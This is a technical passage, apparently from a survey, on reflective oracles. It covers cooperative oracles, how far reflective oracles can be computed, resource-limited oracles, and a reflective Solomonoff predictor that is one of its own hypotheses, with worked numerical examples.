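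Existence proofs don't show how players would reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for this that had already circulated at MIRI. The procedure divides the space of mixed strategies into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by their own payoff at the center, breaking ties in favor of cells that are better for the others. A player rules out a cell by adopting a response map under which they would change strategy from every point in the cell.

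The elimination runs in rounds until one cell is left. At the start of each round, a random draw divides the cells already ruled out among the players, who must keep them ruled out. Each player may then rule out more cells, starting with the remaining one they like least. No other cell can be a Pareto improvement on the final cell, because every player would have ranked that other cell higher, so nobody could have ruled it out while the final cell remained.

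The harder part is to prove that some player can always rule out a cell while at least two remain. If the last player's strategy in their least favorite cell differs from their strategy in another remaining cell, they can rule out the disliked cell by moving toward their strategy in the other one. If the last player's strategy is the same in all the remaining cells, we turn to the next-to-last player, and so on. At least one player's strategy must differ between the remaining cells, because cells that agree in every player's strategy are the same cell.

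The proof is complete, but it covers only the centers of the cells. A commenter pointed out that an optimum among the centers can be far from an optimum of the real game, however small the cells are. The procedure might end at payoffs of (2, 2, 3) when another center pays (100, 100, 2.9999999). The second isn't a Pareto improvement on the first, because the third player gets slightly less. But the real game may have an outcome very close to that second center that pays (100, 100, 3), which is a Pareto improvement. The post's author accepted the objection and proposed the weaker goal of ending near an outcome where no alternative makes every player better off. That result was still to be proved.

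### The gap between strategies and oracles

The proofs about fair sets and cells deal with the probabilities of the players' actions in one game. A cooperative oracle must also answer every other query about every machine. Forum posts from 2018 state that an oracle exists that is almost stratified optimal for all players, and fully so for finite groups that depend only on each other, but they give only a proof sketch. In the other direction, they state that if finitely many machines always halt, query only each other and respond continuously to each other's probabilities, then for each outcome that all of them accept, some reflective oracle produces it.

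Continuity is a severe restriction because an ordinary maximizer switches abruptly from one action to the other when the comparison between them changes sign. When the two actions are equally good, any mixture is acceptable, so the player has a convex set of responses and something has to determine which one it plays. That could be the choice of reflective oracle, since different oracles may answer a balanced query with different probabilities. This is more natural than supposing that the player never halts and the oracle fills in its action, because a real player does act.

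However, the responses obtained in this way need not form a convex set. Suppose player A flips a fair coin. Player B makes the query (A, 0.5) and takes action 3 if the answer is 0. If the answer is 1, B repeats the query, then takes action 1 if the second answer is 1 and action 2 if it is 0. When the oracle answers 1 with probability x, B takes the three actions with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. These are 25%, 25% and 50% for x = 0.5, and 100%, 0% and 0% for x = 1. The point halfway between these responses is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%. B takes action 1 with probability 62.5% only when x ≈ 0.791, and the other two probabilities are then about 16.6% and 20.9%. No oracle produces the halfway response, so the set isn't convex and Kakutani's theorem doesn't apply to B.

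Fallenstein and colleagues' agents avoid this problem when they have two actions, because they make one query and return the answer, so they can play any mixture of the two. That is why every Nash equilibrium comes from a reflective oracle without assuming continuity, while the corresponding result for cooperative oracles still needs that assumption.

### Changing the programs or the form of the answer

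Another approach is to leave the oracle unchanged and write agents that are less easily trapped in a bad fixed point. *Reflective oracles and superationality* sketches an agent that uses the oracle to estimate both players' strategies. If some small shift would benefit both players, the agent shifts its own strategy slightly, so strategies are stable only when no such improvement exists. This leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the agent also cooperates with an opponent that always defects. To prevent this, the post adds a guaranteed minimum payoff, below which the agent defends itself.

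The post also finds that these agents can get stuck in coordination games, including the one above. When both players take action 0, a small increase in either player's probability of action 1 lowers both payoffs. Even if they raise it together, their payoffs start to improve only once it passes 1/3. An agent willing to accept lower payoffs until then could escape, but it would lose out against an opponent who always takes action 0.

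*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) treats the choice among fixed points as a danger. When a forecaster's public answers influence events, a capable system could learn to exploit any freedom to choose among self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig's forecaster therefore reports a set of probabilities, which must be self-consistent. This means that the set contains exactly the probabilities that can result when people adopt some subset of it and act on that subset, including the empty subset, which represents getting no answer. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that there is a smallest self-consistent set, and the forecaster must report that one.

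Suppose the depositors run if the reported set contains a value above 0.4, and stay calm if they get no forecast. The smallest self-consistent set is then {0}, so the forecaster rules out a run. If they would instead run without a forecast, the smallest set is {1}. Always reporting the smallest set leaves the forecaster no choice, but it makes the outcome depend on what the depositors would do without a forecast. Heitzig also defines an alternative, the smallest self-consistent set that contains every self-fulfilling value as well as the no-forecast result. If the depositors would stay calm without a forecast, this set is {0, 1}. It includes both possibilities, but announcing it would start a run.

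## How far a reflective oracle can be computed

The fixed-point theorem shows that reflective oracles exist but doesn't give a way to find one. An ordinary program can find correct answers to any precision for some finite sets of queries. For all queries together, a program can only produce guesses that eventually settle, and it can't determine when they have settled.

### A finite set of queries as a game

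Fallenstein and colleagues turn the search for an oracle into a search for a Nash equilibrium. They start with a finite set R of n queries that is closed and bounded. R is closed if the machines in it make only queries that are also in R, whatever answers they receive. It is bounded if, for some number B, none of these machines calls the oracle more than B times in one run. A set containing a machine that repeats a query until it gets the answer 1 is not bounded.

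For n queries with at most B calls each, the game has n(2B + 1) players, because each query gets one main player, B copy players and B auxiliary players. Ten queries with at most three calls each therefore need 70 players. Each player chooses 0 or 1. In any equilibrium, the probability that a main player chooses 1 is a correct probability for the oracle to answer 1 to that player's query.

For the main player of the query (M, p), action 0 has a payoff of p and action 1 has an expected payoff of P(M = 1). The player must therefore take action 1 if P(M = 1) is above p and action 0 if it is below p. The definition of a reflective oracle requires the same of the oracle's answers.

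The game sets the payoff for action 1 by using the copies' actions as the answers to M's oracle calls. Because M makes at most B calls, we can list every possible combination of answers and write P(M = 1) as a polynomial in the answer probabilities. For example, the liar that queries itself twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0 has P(M = 1) = (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x², where x is the probability that the oracle answers 1. A main player who takes action 1 receives 1, loses 2 if the first copy takes action 1, and gains 1 if both copies do. If each copy independently takes action 1 with probability x, the average payoff is (1 − x)².

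### Why a copy must match its original

This works only if each copy uses the same probability as its main player. The auxiliary player enforces this through a variant of Matching Pennies. A copy gets 1 if its action matches the auxiliary player's, and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player gets 1 if its action matches the main player's and the copy's action does not.

The main player takes action 1 with probability q, and the copy takes it with probability c. The auxiliary player's expected payoff is c(1 − q) from action 0 and q(1 − c) from action 1, a difference of c − q. If c is above q, the auxiliary player always takes action 0. The copy does best by matching it, so c is 0, which contradicts the assumption that c is above q. If c is below q, both always take action 1, so c is 1, which is also a contradiction. Therefore, c = q.

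### The liar machine as a three-player game

The simplest liar machine makes only the query (M, 0.5), and makes it once, so its game has three players.

| Player | Payoff for action 0 | Payoff for action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 0.5 | 1 if the copy takes 0, otherwise 0 |
| Copy | 1 if the auxiliary player takes 0, otherwise 0 | 1 if the auxiliary player takes 1, otherwise 0 |
| Auxiliary | 1 if the main player takes 0 and the copy takes 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if the main player takes 1 and the copy takes 0, otherwise 0 |

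Let x be the main player's probability of action 1. The copy must use the same x, so the main player's expected payoff from action 1 is 1 − x. If x were below 0.5, action 1 would be better and x would have to be 1. Likewise, x can't be above 0.5, because action 0 would then be better and x would have to be 0. So x is 0.5, the fair coin flip that every reflective oracle must use for this query. Since the copy also mixes, its two actions must have the same expected payoff, so the auxiliary player must choose evenly too.

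The copy is necessary even though the liar makes only one call. If the main player's payoff depended on its own action instead, the payoff would be 0 for action 1 and 0.5 for action 0. The player would always take action 0, so the oracle would always answer 0 and the liar would always output 1, making the answer wrong. With a copy, the main player treats the answers that M receives as fixed while it chooses.

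Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria therefore also finds reflective answers for R, so these answers are computable. Computing them may take a long time, however, because finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in a large class of fixed-point searches.

Many machines do not belong to any finite closed set. For example, a machine that picks a program at random and queries the oracle about it may ask about any program. The machines that matter most for a theory of prediction are like this, so we also need a way to approximate the whole oracle.

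### Searching for the whole oracle

Leike and colleagues list all possible queries and build the oracle in levels. A partial oracle at level k assigns a probability of answering 1 to only the first k queries, and each probability must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. At level 1 the options are 0, 1/2 and 1. At level 3 there are nine options for each of three queries, which makes 729 partial oracles, and at level 10 there are about 10³⁰.

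A program can check in finite time whether a partial oracle is consistent so far. It takes the machines that appear in the first k queries and runs each for at most k steps, with every possible sequence of coin flips. If a machine makes a query to which the partial oracle assigns probability y, the simulated answer is 1 with probability y − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − y − 2⁻ᵏ, where a negative number counts as zero. In the remaining cases the simulation breaks off without an output. It also breaks off if the machine asks about a query that is not among the first k. (Leike and colleagues' definition subtracts only half as much, but their proof needs the full 2⁻ᵏ, which Wyeth and colleagues use.)

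Because of these losses, the check gives lower bounds on each machine's probabilities of outputting 0 and 1. The partial oracle passes if it meets the two conditions for reflectivity with these lower bounds in place of the true probabilities. For example, if the lower bound on the probability of outputting 1 is above p, the partial oracle must answer 1 with certainty.

Suppose the liar's query comes first in the list and the liar finishes within four steps. Then a partial oracle at level k, where k is at least 4, passes the check for this query only if y is within 2⁻ᵏ of 0.5. At level 4, y can be 7/16, 8/16 or 9/16. At level 10, y must be within a thousandth of 0.5.

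To extend a partial oracle from level k to level k + 1, the program assigns a probability to one more query and may change each old probability by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. For example, if the liar's probability is 9/16 at level 4, it can be 17/32, 18/32 or 19/32 at level 5, but only 17/32 passes the check. The maximum change halves at each level, so all later extensions together can change a probability from level k by at most 2⁻ᵏ.

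The search starts at level 1 and repeatedly looks for an extension that passes. If a partial oracle has none, the program goes back a level and tries another option. This can be necessary when a machine is slow. Suppose a machine S runs for a million steps and then outputs 1. Below level 1,000,000, the check stops before S outputs anything, so any answer to the query (S, 0.5) passes, and the search might settle on 0 early on. Near level 1,000,000, the check reaches S's output and the answer must be 1, but extensions can't change the answer from 0 to 1. The program then has to work through all the possible extensions of the early choice before it changes that choice.

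The search can always continue because a true reflective oracle exists, which the proof gets from the fixed-point theorem. Rounding that oracle's probabilities to the grid at every level gives partial oracles that all pass the check, each extending the one before. There are only finitely many partial oracles at each level, and the program never returns to one after ruling out all its extensions. It therefore changes its choice at each level only finitely many times. The choice at level 1 eventually becomes final, then the choice at level 2, and so on.

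These final choices converge to a reflective oracle. As k grows, the simulations run longer and lose less, so the lower bounds rise to the true probabilities. If P(M = 1) is above p, the lower bound eventually exceeds p, and from then on the check requires the answer 1. The same argument applies to the answer 0.

### Guesses without a deadline

The search shows that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Leike and colleagues compare a program that computes a value in the limit to an anytime algorithm. We can stop it whenever we like and read off its current guess. The guess is close to the right value if the program has run for long enough, but we don't know how long that is.

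The uncertainty comes entirely from backtracking. If we knew that the choice at level 20 was final, we would know the oracle's first 20 answers to within a millionth, because later extensions can't change them by more than that. But a choice is final only if no slow machine's output will ever refute it. If S runs an unfamiliar program and outputs 1 when that program stops, we may not know whether S will ever output anything.

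Leike and colleagues say that their results can be "computationally approximated arbitrarily closely". This is true in the limit, but it doesn't bound the error if a user stops the program at a particular time.

### More than two outputs

Wyeth and colleagues extend the search to any finite alphabet of output symbols. Since the symbols' crossover values must sum to 1, the check includes further conditions:

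- As the threshold rises, the probability of answering 1 never rises.
- For each machine, input and symbol, the answer is random at no more than one threshold.
- If we take the highest threshold with the answer 1 for each symbol, these thresholds sum to at most 1.
- If we take the lowest threshold with the answer 0 for each symbol, these thresholds sum to at least 1.

Suppose a machine with possible outputs a, b and c never stops, and the list so far contains queries about it at 0.25 and 0.5. A partial oracle that answers 1 at 0.5 for a and b, and 1 at 0.25 for c, fails because the crossover values would have to sum to at least 1.25. A partial oracle that answers 0 at 0.25 for all three symbols fails because the crossover values could sum to at most 0.75. In the limit, the lower and upper bounds on the sum both converge to 1.

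With two symbols, the same construction yields a step reflective oracle, which Leike and colleagues' search doesn't guarantee. Wyeth and colleagues also note that one partial oracle may extend several others, so the search doesn't move through a tree. For example, 17/32 is a possible next step from both 8/16 and 9/16. The program can skip a partial oracle it has already ruled out by another route.

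### Why no reflective oracle is computable

Suppose an ordinary program could compute, to any precision, the probability that a reflective oracle O answers 1 to a given query. We could then write a program T that estimates this probability for the query (T, 0.5) to within 1/3. T outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

T flips no coins and makes no queries, so it gives the same output every time. If that output is 1, O must answer 1 with certainty, so T's estimate is at least 2/3 and T outputs 0. If the output is 0, O must answer 0 with certainty, so the estimate is at most 1/3 and T outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no reflective oracle is computable. The liar machine avoids this contradiction because it receives only one random answer, whereas T would estimate the probability of each answer.

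It also follows that no program can calculate, for each query, a time by which the search's guesses are close to their limit. With such a program, we could run the search until that time and read off the answer, which would make the oracle computable.

### Why a reflective oracle is not a halting oracle

We can't solve the halting problem just by asking the oracle about a machine that runs a given program and outputs 1 if the program stops. If the program stops, the oracle must answer 1 at threshold 0.5. If the program runs forever, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may answer 0 or 1. An answer of 0 therefore proves that the program never stops, but an answer of 1 is possible in either case.

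Leike and colleagues prove that no method can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Suppose that some machine H, run with any reflective oracle, outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 for programs that halt and below 1/2 for programs that don't. If H is run with the limit-computable oracle O from the search, a query about H at threshold 1/2 has a definite and correct answer for every program, so machines that use O can decide the halting problem.

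Such machines could also compute O's own probabilities to any precision. The only obstacle was not knowing whether the search would later abandon a choice. This is a halting question, since a program that tries all extensions of a partial oracle halts exactly when they all fail. A machine could therefore check whether this program halts for each partial oracle in turn, and keep only those that the search would never have to abandon. T can then be rebuilt with access to O. T's oracle calls all have definite answers, so its output is still fixed and the same contradiction follows.

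This result may seem surprising, because a reflective oracle gives definite answers about what programs output. Leike and colleagues explain that because the oracle can randomize, its answers don't contain enough information to determine whether a program halts.

Some reflective oracles do decide the halting problem, although the proof rules out a method that works with every reflective oracle. Every probability distribution over infinite sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, including the distribution that assigns probability 1 to the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. An oracle that makes this distribution computable encodes the solution to the halting problem in its answers about a machine that never halts. By the argument above, such an oracle can't be limit-computable.

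### Between the computable and the limit-computable

Wyeth and colleagues call a quantity estimable if a program can compute it to any requested precision, which is the usual definition of a computable real number. They prove that for every estimable distribution over infinite sequences, there is a single machine that computes it with any reflective oracle. The machine finds the probability of the next bit by dividing the probability of the extended string by that of the string so far. The division may run forever if the string so far has probability zero, and the oracle then supplies an arbitrary forecast. The forecast makes no difference, since every continuation also has probability zero.

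A reflective oracle also makes some distributions computable that no ordinary program can estimate. To see why, consider a list of all programs that take a number and always stop with output 0 or 1. No program that always stops can compute f(i, n), the output of the ith program on the number n. If one could, the program that outputs 1 − f(n, n) on each number n would be on the list at some position i. Then f(i, i) would equal 1 − f(i, i), which is impossible when f(i, i) is 0 or 1.

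With a reflective oracle, the corresponding list exists. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (SamEisenstat, 2017) constructs it by replacing every oracle machine with one that samples from its completion and so always stops. Machines that already always stopped keep their probabilities, so the list includes all of them, and a machine can produce the list. The program that does the opposite is still on the list at some position i, but this is no contradiction, because the equation now concerns probabilities and holds when the ith machine outputs 1 with probability one half on input i.

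Kusum shows that a single distribution over bit sequences can hold all of this information. The construction numbers every pair of an oracle machine and a history of earlier bits. For pair n, let p be the completed probability that the machine outputs 1 after that history. After the string of n − 1 ones followed by a zero, the distribution assigns probability 1/3 + p/3 to the next bit being 1. If p is 0.6, for example, this forecast is about 0.533. Tripling the forecast and subtracting 1 recovers p. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so storing the information changes at most one forecast along any sequence.

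If an ordinary program could estimate this distribution, it could estimate the probabilities of every machine on SamEisenstat's list. For every i, it could then do the opposite of what the ith machine probably does on input i, which would lead to the same contradiction as before. So the distributions computable with a reflective oracle include all the estimable ones and at least one more.

With the oracle from the search, all of these distributions are also limit-computable. A machine with a halting oracle could compute the reflective oracle's answer probabilities and then find each completed probability by binary search, and anything such a machine can compute to any precision is limit-computable. But these distributions don't include every limit-computable one. The sequence that records which programs halt is limit-computable, because an algorithm can output 0 for each program and change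 it to 1 if that program halts. If the oracle from the search made this sequence computable, the oracle would solve the halting problem, which the earlier proof rules out.

So for this oracle, the class lies strictly between the estimable and the limit-computable distributions. Every distribution is computable with at least one reflective oracle. The estimable distributions are computable with all reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any others are.

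### Oracles for machines with limited time

We could avoid these problems by requiring less of the oracle. The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* considers oracles that must be right only about machines that stop within a time limit. The machines may query the same oracle, and the oracle may give any answer about machines that take too long.

The obvious definition adds a number n to each query and requires a correct answer if the machine stops within some polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. The post shows that this doesn't limit how long a computation the oracle must predict. Let L be a program that runs for an enormous but finite time. A machine can take n as input and simulate L for n steps. If L has stopped, the machine returns L's output. If it hasn't, the machine queries the oracle for its own output on the input 2ⁿ and returns the answer. Writing 2ⁿ in binary takes only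 about n steps, so the machine always stops within the limit and the oracle must predict it correctly. Starting from 10, the inputs are 10, 1,024 and then 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with more than 300 digits. After enough calls the input exceeds L's running time, so the oracle's answers must give L's output.

The post's remedy is to use the starting input to limit the running time and query length of every machine that the chain of calls asks about. There are only finitely many queries of a given length, so machines that stay within the limit form a finite group that query only each other, and an equilibrium exists for that group. If the machines break the limit, the oracle may answer anything. This reduces the problem to the finite case, and the post describes these oracles as explicitly computable.

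The post sketches a proof that an oracle required to be right only about fast machines would still be powerful. A fast machine could use it to carry out any computation that fits within a given amount of memory, even one that takes far longer than the time limit. The machine simulates a few steps, then asks the oracle about a second machine that starts from the resulting state and does the same. Every machine in the chain is fast, so the oracle must be right about each of them, and the final answer passes back to the first machine. The queries stay short because they need to describe only the contents of the memory.

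A second sketch covers search problems whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose a machine guesses a random 20-bit string and outputs 1 only if the string solves the problem. If a solution exists, the machine outputs 1 with probability at least one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Otherwise, it never outputs 1. A single query with a threshold of one in two million therefore determines whether a solution exists. A fast way to compute the oracle's answers would also solve every such search problem quickly, so computing them may still take a very long time.

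The post suggests that such an oracle could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, a variant of AIXI that limits running time and program length. Another post, *bounded oracle induction*, uses a bounded reflective oracle to rederive logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved.

These results are much less secure than those about unlimited oracles. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes its results as very preliminary and says its theorems took about two hours to work out. One commenter found the proof about memory unclear and thought the argument for the oracles' existence was not yet rigorous, though they expected it to work. They also asked for an upper limit on what machines with such an oracle can solve, which the post doesn't provide.

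## A universal predictor that is one of its own hypotheses

A machine needs a program's text to query a reflective oracle about that program. A predictor given only data has to infer which program might be producing them. Solomonoff induction is the standard ideal method for this, but it can't model a world that contains a Solomonoff inductor. A version that uses a reflective oracle can, because it is one of its own hypotheses.

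### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published the method in 1964. It forecasts a sequence of bits one at a time, and its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing the sequence. A program of n bits starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. No program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The forecast for the next bit is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts. After each bit, the method multiplies each program's weight by the probability the program gave to that bit, then rescales the weights.

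Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a fair coin with weight 3/4 and a source that always produces 1 with weight 1/4. After three 1s, multiplying each weight by the probability of those bits under its hypothesis gives 3/4 × 1/8, or about 0.094, for the coin and 1/4 for the other source. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is then about 0.86. After ten 1s, it is above 0.998.

This mixture gives every string at least 1/4 of the probability that the always-1 source gives it. A predictor dominates a hypothesis if it always gives the data at least some fixed positive fraction of the hypothesis's probability. Solomonoff's mixture dominates each of its hypotheses, and for a 100-bit program the fraction is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

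Even such a tiny fraction is useful, because it limits the predictor's total loss over any number of bits. The log loss of a forecast is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, so a forecast of 1/2 has a loss of one bit. Over a whole string, the log losses add up to −log₂ of the string's probability. The predictor's total loss therefore never exceeds that of the 100-bit program by more than 100 bits, even after billions of forecasts.

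If one of the hypotheses is the true source, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities. Solomonoff proved that the expected sum of squared errors is finite (recounted in Milovanov, 2020, *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence*). For a 100-bit source, this expected sum is at most (100 × ln 2)/2, or about 35, so the expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 is below 3,500. The guarantee holds on average and with probability 1, but it can fail on individual sequences. Milovanov describes a sequence that passes every effective test for fair coin flips, but on which some universal mixtures predict badly.

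### Why the ordinary version cannot model a world that contains it

Solomonoff's mixture includes programs that print a few bits and then nothing more, so it is a semimeasure. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), a program can approximate the mixture's probability of any string from below. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, and these ratios are only limit-computable. Without the programs that stop printing, the mixture isn't even limit-computable for some universal machines.

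*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) shows that the mixture is not computable. If it were, a program could, like the liar machine, always print the bit to which the mixture assigned the lower probability. The mixture would then never learn to predict that program, even though the program is one of its own hypotheses.

No ordinary program can produce this contrary sequence, but a world that contains a Solomonoff inductor could produce it by reading each forecast and doing the opposite. That world is uncomputable, so it is not among the inductor's hypotheses and, as jessicata notes, the guarantee of accuracy no longer applies. Like AIXI, the inductor is more powerful than anything in the worlds it considers.

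### The reflective version

In their paper on reflective Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein and colleagues use probabilistic oracle machines as hypotheses. Each machine takes the bits so far and outputs the next one. If a machine might run forever, the predictor replaces it with one that samples from the original's completion.

The predictor then works by rejection sampling:

1. Pick a machine N at random, with short machines more likely.
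2. Accept N with the probability that N gives to the bits seen so far. Otherwise, go back to step 1.
3. Run N on those bits and output the result.

In the two-hypothesis example, after three 1s the predictor picks the fair coin with probability 3/4 and then accepts it with probability 1/8. It picks the always-1 source with probability 1/4 and always accepts it. The accepted machine is therefore the always-1 source about 73% of the time, and the output is 1 with probability 0.86, the same forecast as before. The loop ends with probability 1 because some machines, such as the fair coin, give every string a positive probability.

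This procedure requires only a reflective oracle, so the predictor is a probabilistic oracle machine like its hypotheses. Other machines can therefore query the oracle about the predictor's forecasts. Fallenstein and colleagues state that these forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any world that a probabilistic oracle machine can produce.

Their example is a contrary world W, which queries the oracle on whether the predictor's forecast of a 1 is above 0.5 and outputs the opposite. Suppose W has 90% of the weight, and the other hypotheses give the next 1 a probability of 0.7 on average. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, the forecast is 0.9 × (1 − x) + 0.07. The forecast can't be above 0.5, because the oracle would then always answer 1, which makes the forecast 0.07. It can't be below 0.5 either, because x would then be 0 and the forecast 0.97. So the forecast is exactly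 0.5, x is about 0.52, and W outputs 1 with probability 0.48. As W's weight approaches 1, this probability approaches 0.5, which matches the forecast.

### Using Solomonoff's own weights

To pick machines at random, rejection sampling needs weights that the predictor can compute to any precision. A commenter on *single bit reflective oracles are enough* points out that this rules out the usual weights in Solomonoff induction, 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the hypothesis. No program can compute K. A machine can only approximate the weight from below by searching for shorter programs, and it cannot compute how far the estimate is from the true weight.

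*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that simpler weights, such as 3⁻ⁿ for a machine whose text has n bits, would be enough for convergence. Weights of 2⁻ᴷ give a better bound on the loss. Suppose a hypothesis contains a table of a million bits that a 300-bit program can generate. The predictor could fall about 1.6 million bits behind this hypothesis with the simpler weights, but at most little more than 300 bits behind with 2⁻ᴷ.

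Wyeth and colleagues build a predictor for such weights. They present it as a mixture over players' strategies, but the same construction works for sequences of bits. Let m(x) be the weighted sum of the probabilities that all hypotheses give to the string x. The natural forecast of a 1 after x is m(x1)/m(x), but a machine may be unable to sample a bit with this probability.

The difficulty comes from how a machine samples when it has only lower bounds on its output probabilities. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and reserves parts of that interval for the outputs 0 and 1. As the bounds rise, it reserves more of the interval, and when the random number falls in a reserved part, it prints the corresponding bit and stops. The bounds must never fall, because the machine may already have printed a bit based on them. But the machine can approximate both m(x1) and m(x) only from below, and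 a rise in its estimate of m(x) lowers the estimated ratio m(x1)/m(x).

The solution is a machine Q that divides instead by Q̄(x), the probability that its own completion gives to x. After x, Q outputs 1 with probability m(x1)/Q̄(x) and 0 with probability m(x0)/Q̄(x). A binary search with the oracle finds Q̄(x) to any precision, so the estimates of these ratios can rise with the estimates of m(x1) and m(x0) and never have to fall. In this search, Q queries the oracle about itself, and it never runs itself. It needs its own description to write the queries, and Kleene's theorem provides that description.

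When the weights sum to less than 1, Q sometimes runs forever, and the oracle fills in the missing probability. For example, if the fair coin has weight 0.5 and the always-1 source has weight 0.25, Q first outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.25, and otherwise never stops. If the oracle completes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, then after a 1, Q outputs another 1 with probability m(11)/0.6 = 0.375/0.6 = 0.625. Completion can only raise this probability, so the completed probability of 11 is at least 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375, which is m(11).

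The 0.6 cancels, and the same happens at every step. If Q̄(x) is at least m(x), then Q's two output probabilities sum to at most 1, and Q̄(x1) is at least Q̄(x) × m(x1)/Q̄(x) = m(x1). So Q̄ gives every string at least as much probability as the weighted sum does, and therefore dominates every hypothesis. It may differ from the weighted sum in more than scale, because the oracle determines how the missing probability is divided. Q̄ is the completion of an oracle machine, so it is one of the hypotheses that it dominates.

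### Hypotheses built from the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum starts from this predictor, with the weights 2⁻ᴷ, and studies the consequences of its being in its own class. A rule can turn the predictor's forecasts into other forecasts, for example by averaging each one with 0.5, raising every forecast below 0.1 to 0.1, or following the predictor only at odd positions. Kusum proves that if a program can carry out such a rule to any desired precision, using approximations of the predictor's forecasts, the result is also one of the hypotheses.

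The proof builds an oracle machine that finds the predictor's forecasts by binary search, applies the rule, and samples a bit with the resulting probability. The oracle may answer at random in a balanced case, so the machine stores every approximation it has used. Otherwise, two searches for the same forecast might return slightly different numbers, and the rule might then behave inconsistently.

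Since the predictor dominates all its hypotheses, it also dominates every such revision of itself. If a rule takes K bits to describe, given the predictor's forecasts, then its total log loss is never more than K + C bits below the predictor's, where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. The bound holds at every time and on every sequence, even one that an adversary chooses. Any average advantage the rule has per forecast must therefore shrink toward zero. If K + C = 100, for example, the advantage is at most 0.0001 bits per forecast after a million forecasts.

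### Rules that cover only part of the data

*Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies sequences where each even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. It is easy to learn to predict the even bits. But if no program can generate the odd bits, the whole sequence has no computable source, and Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply. Classification has the same structure, since a simple rule may link images of letters to their labels even if no simple process generates the images.

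Lattimore and colleagues prove that the ordinary Solomonoff mixture can fail to learn the even-bits rule. Their counterexample uses strings after which the mixture assigns little probability to any further bit. To construct one, they choose a large number n and start with the empty string. They approximate the mixture from below, and whenever they find that a one-bit extension of the current string has probability above 2⁻ⁿ, they append the other bit instead. Each step excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so the process must end.

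Both extensions of the final string then have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. The string itself is far more probable, because a short program that contains only n can follow the same procedure, print the string, and then print nothing more. That program is about 2 log₂ n bits long plus a constant, so the string's probability is at least roughly 1/n². For large n, the mixture therefore assigns a probability near 1 to the sequence ending after this string. Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings and write every bit twice. At infinitely many even positions, the mixture still gives a fixed positive probability to the sequence having ended, so the probability it gives the correct bit doesn't converge to 1.

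The failure comes from the probability lost to programs that stop printing. If we rescale the forecasts of 0 and 1 so that they sum to 1, the predictor learns the rule. Lattimore and colleagues prove this for any computable rule that makes infinitely many predictions and is always right when it makes one. Their proof doesn't cover rules that give probabilities, and it gives no rate of convergence.

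With a reflective oracle, the log-loss bound settles the even-bits case directly. Consider a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts at odd positions and repeats the previous bit at even positions. It is in the class because it is a simple revision of the predictor. It has the same loss as the predictor on the odd bits and no loss on the even bits, so the predictor's total loss on the even bits is at most K + C. If K + C is 100, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, whatever the odd bits are.

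This argument doesn't work for the ordinary mixture, because none of its hypotheses can copy the mixture's forecasts at the odd positions. Since 1 − q is at most −ln q, the bound also implies that the probabilities the reflective predictor gives to wrong even bits add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69. Lattimore and colleagues had asked whether a bound of this kind holds for the rescaled ordinary mixture.

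Kusum obtains the even-bits result from a more general theorem about partial models, which specify only a range for the probability of the next 1. The range may be 0.7 to 0.9 after some histories, and it is 0 to 1 where the model makes no prediction. Suppose a program can compute the ends of each range and the true probabilities always lie inside. Let d be the distance from the predictor's forecast to the range, with d = 0 if the forecast is inside. Then the expected sum of d² is at most (K + C) × (ln 2)/2, where K is now the length of a description of the ranges. The forecasts therefore approach the ranges with probability 1. If K + C is 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss their range by more than 0.1 is below 3,500.

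The proof again uses a revision of the predictor, which moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest end. If the forecast is 0.5 and the range is 0.7 to 0.9, the revision forecasts 0.7. If the true probability is also 0.7, the revision's expected gain in log loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082. This is the smallest possible gain, because a higher true probability would make it larger. In general the gain is at least 2d², which is 0.08 here. Since the total gain can't exceed (K + C) × ln 2, the sum of d² must be finite.

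If the two ends of the range are equal, the partial model gives an exact probability. The theorem then shows that the reflective predictor learns rules such as "after 11, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.8", even if the other bits follow no computable rule. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether the rescaled ordinary mixture learns such rules, and Kusum's result doesn't settle that. An extension covers claims about several bits at once, for instance that at least two of the next five bits will probably be 1s.

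Kosoy had earlier built a forecaster that learns a much wider variety of partial models. Kusum's theorem covers only ranges for probabilities, but it bounds the total error of the Solomonoff-style predictor itself.

### Calibration on every sequence

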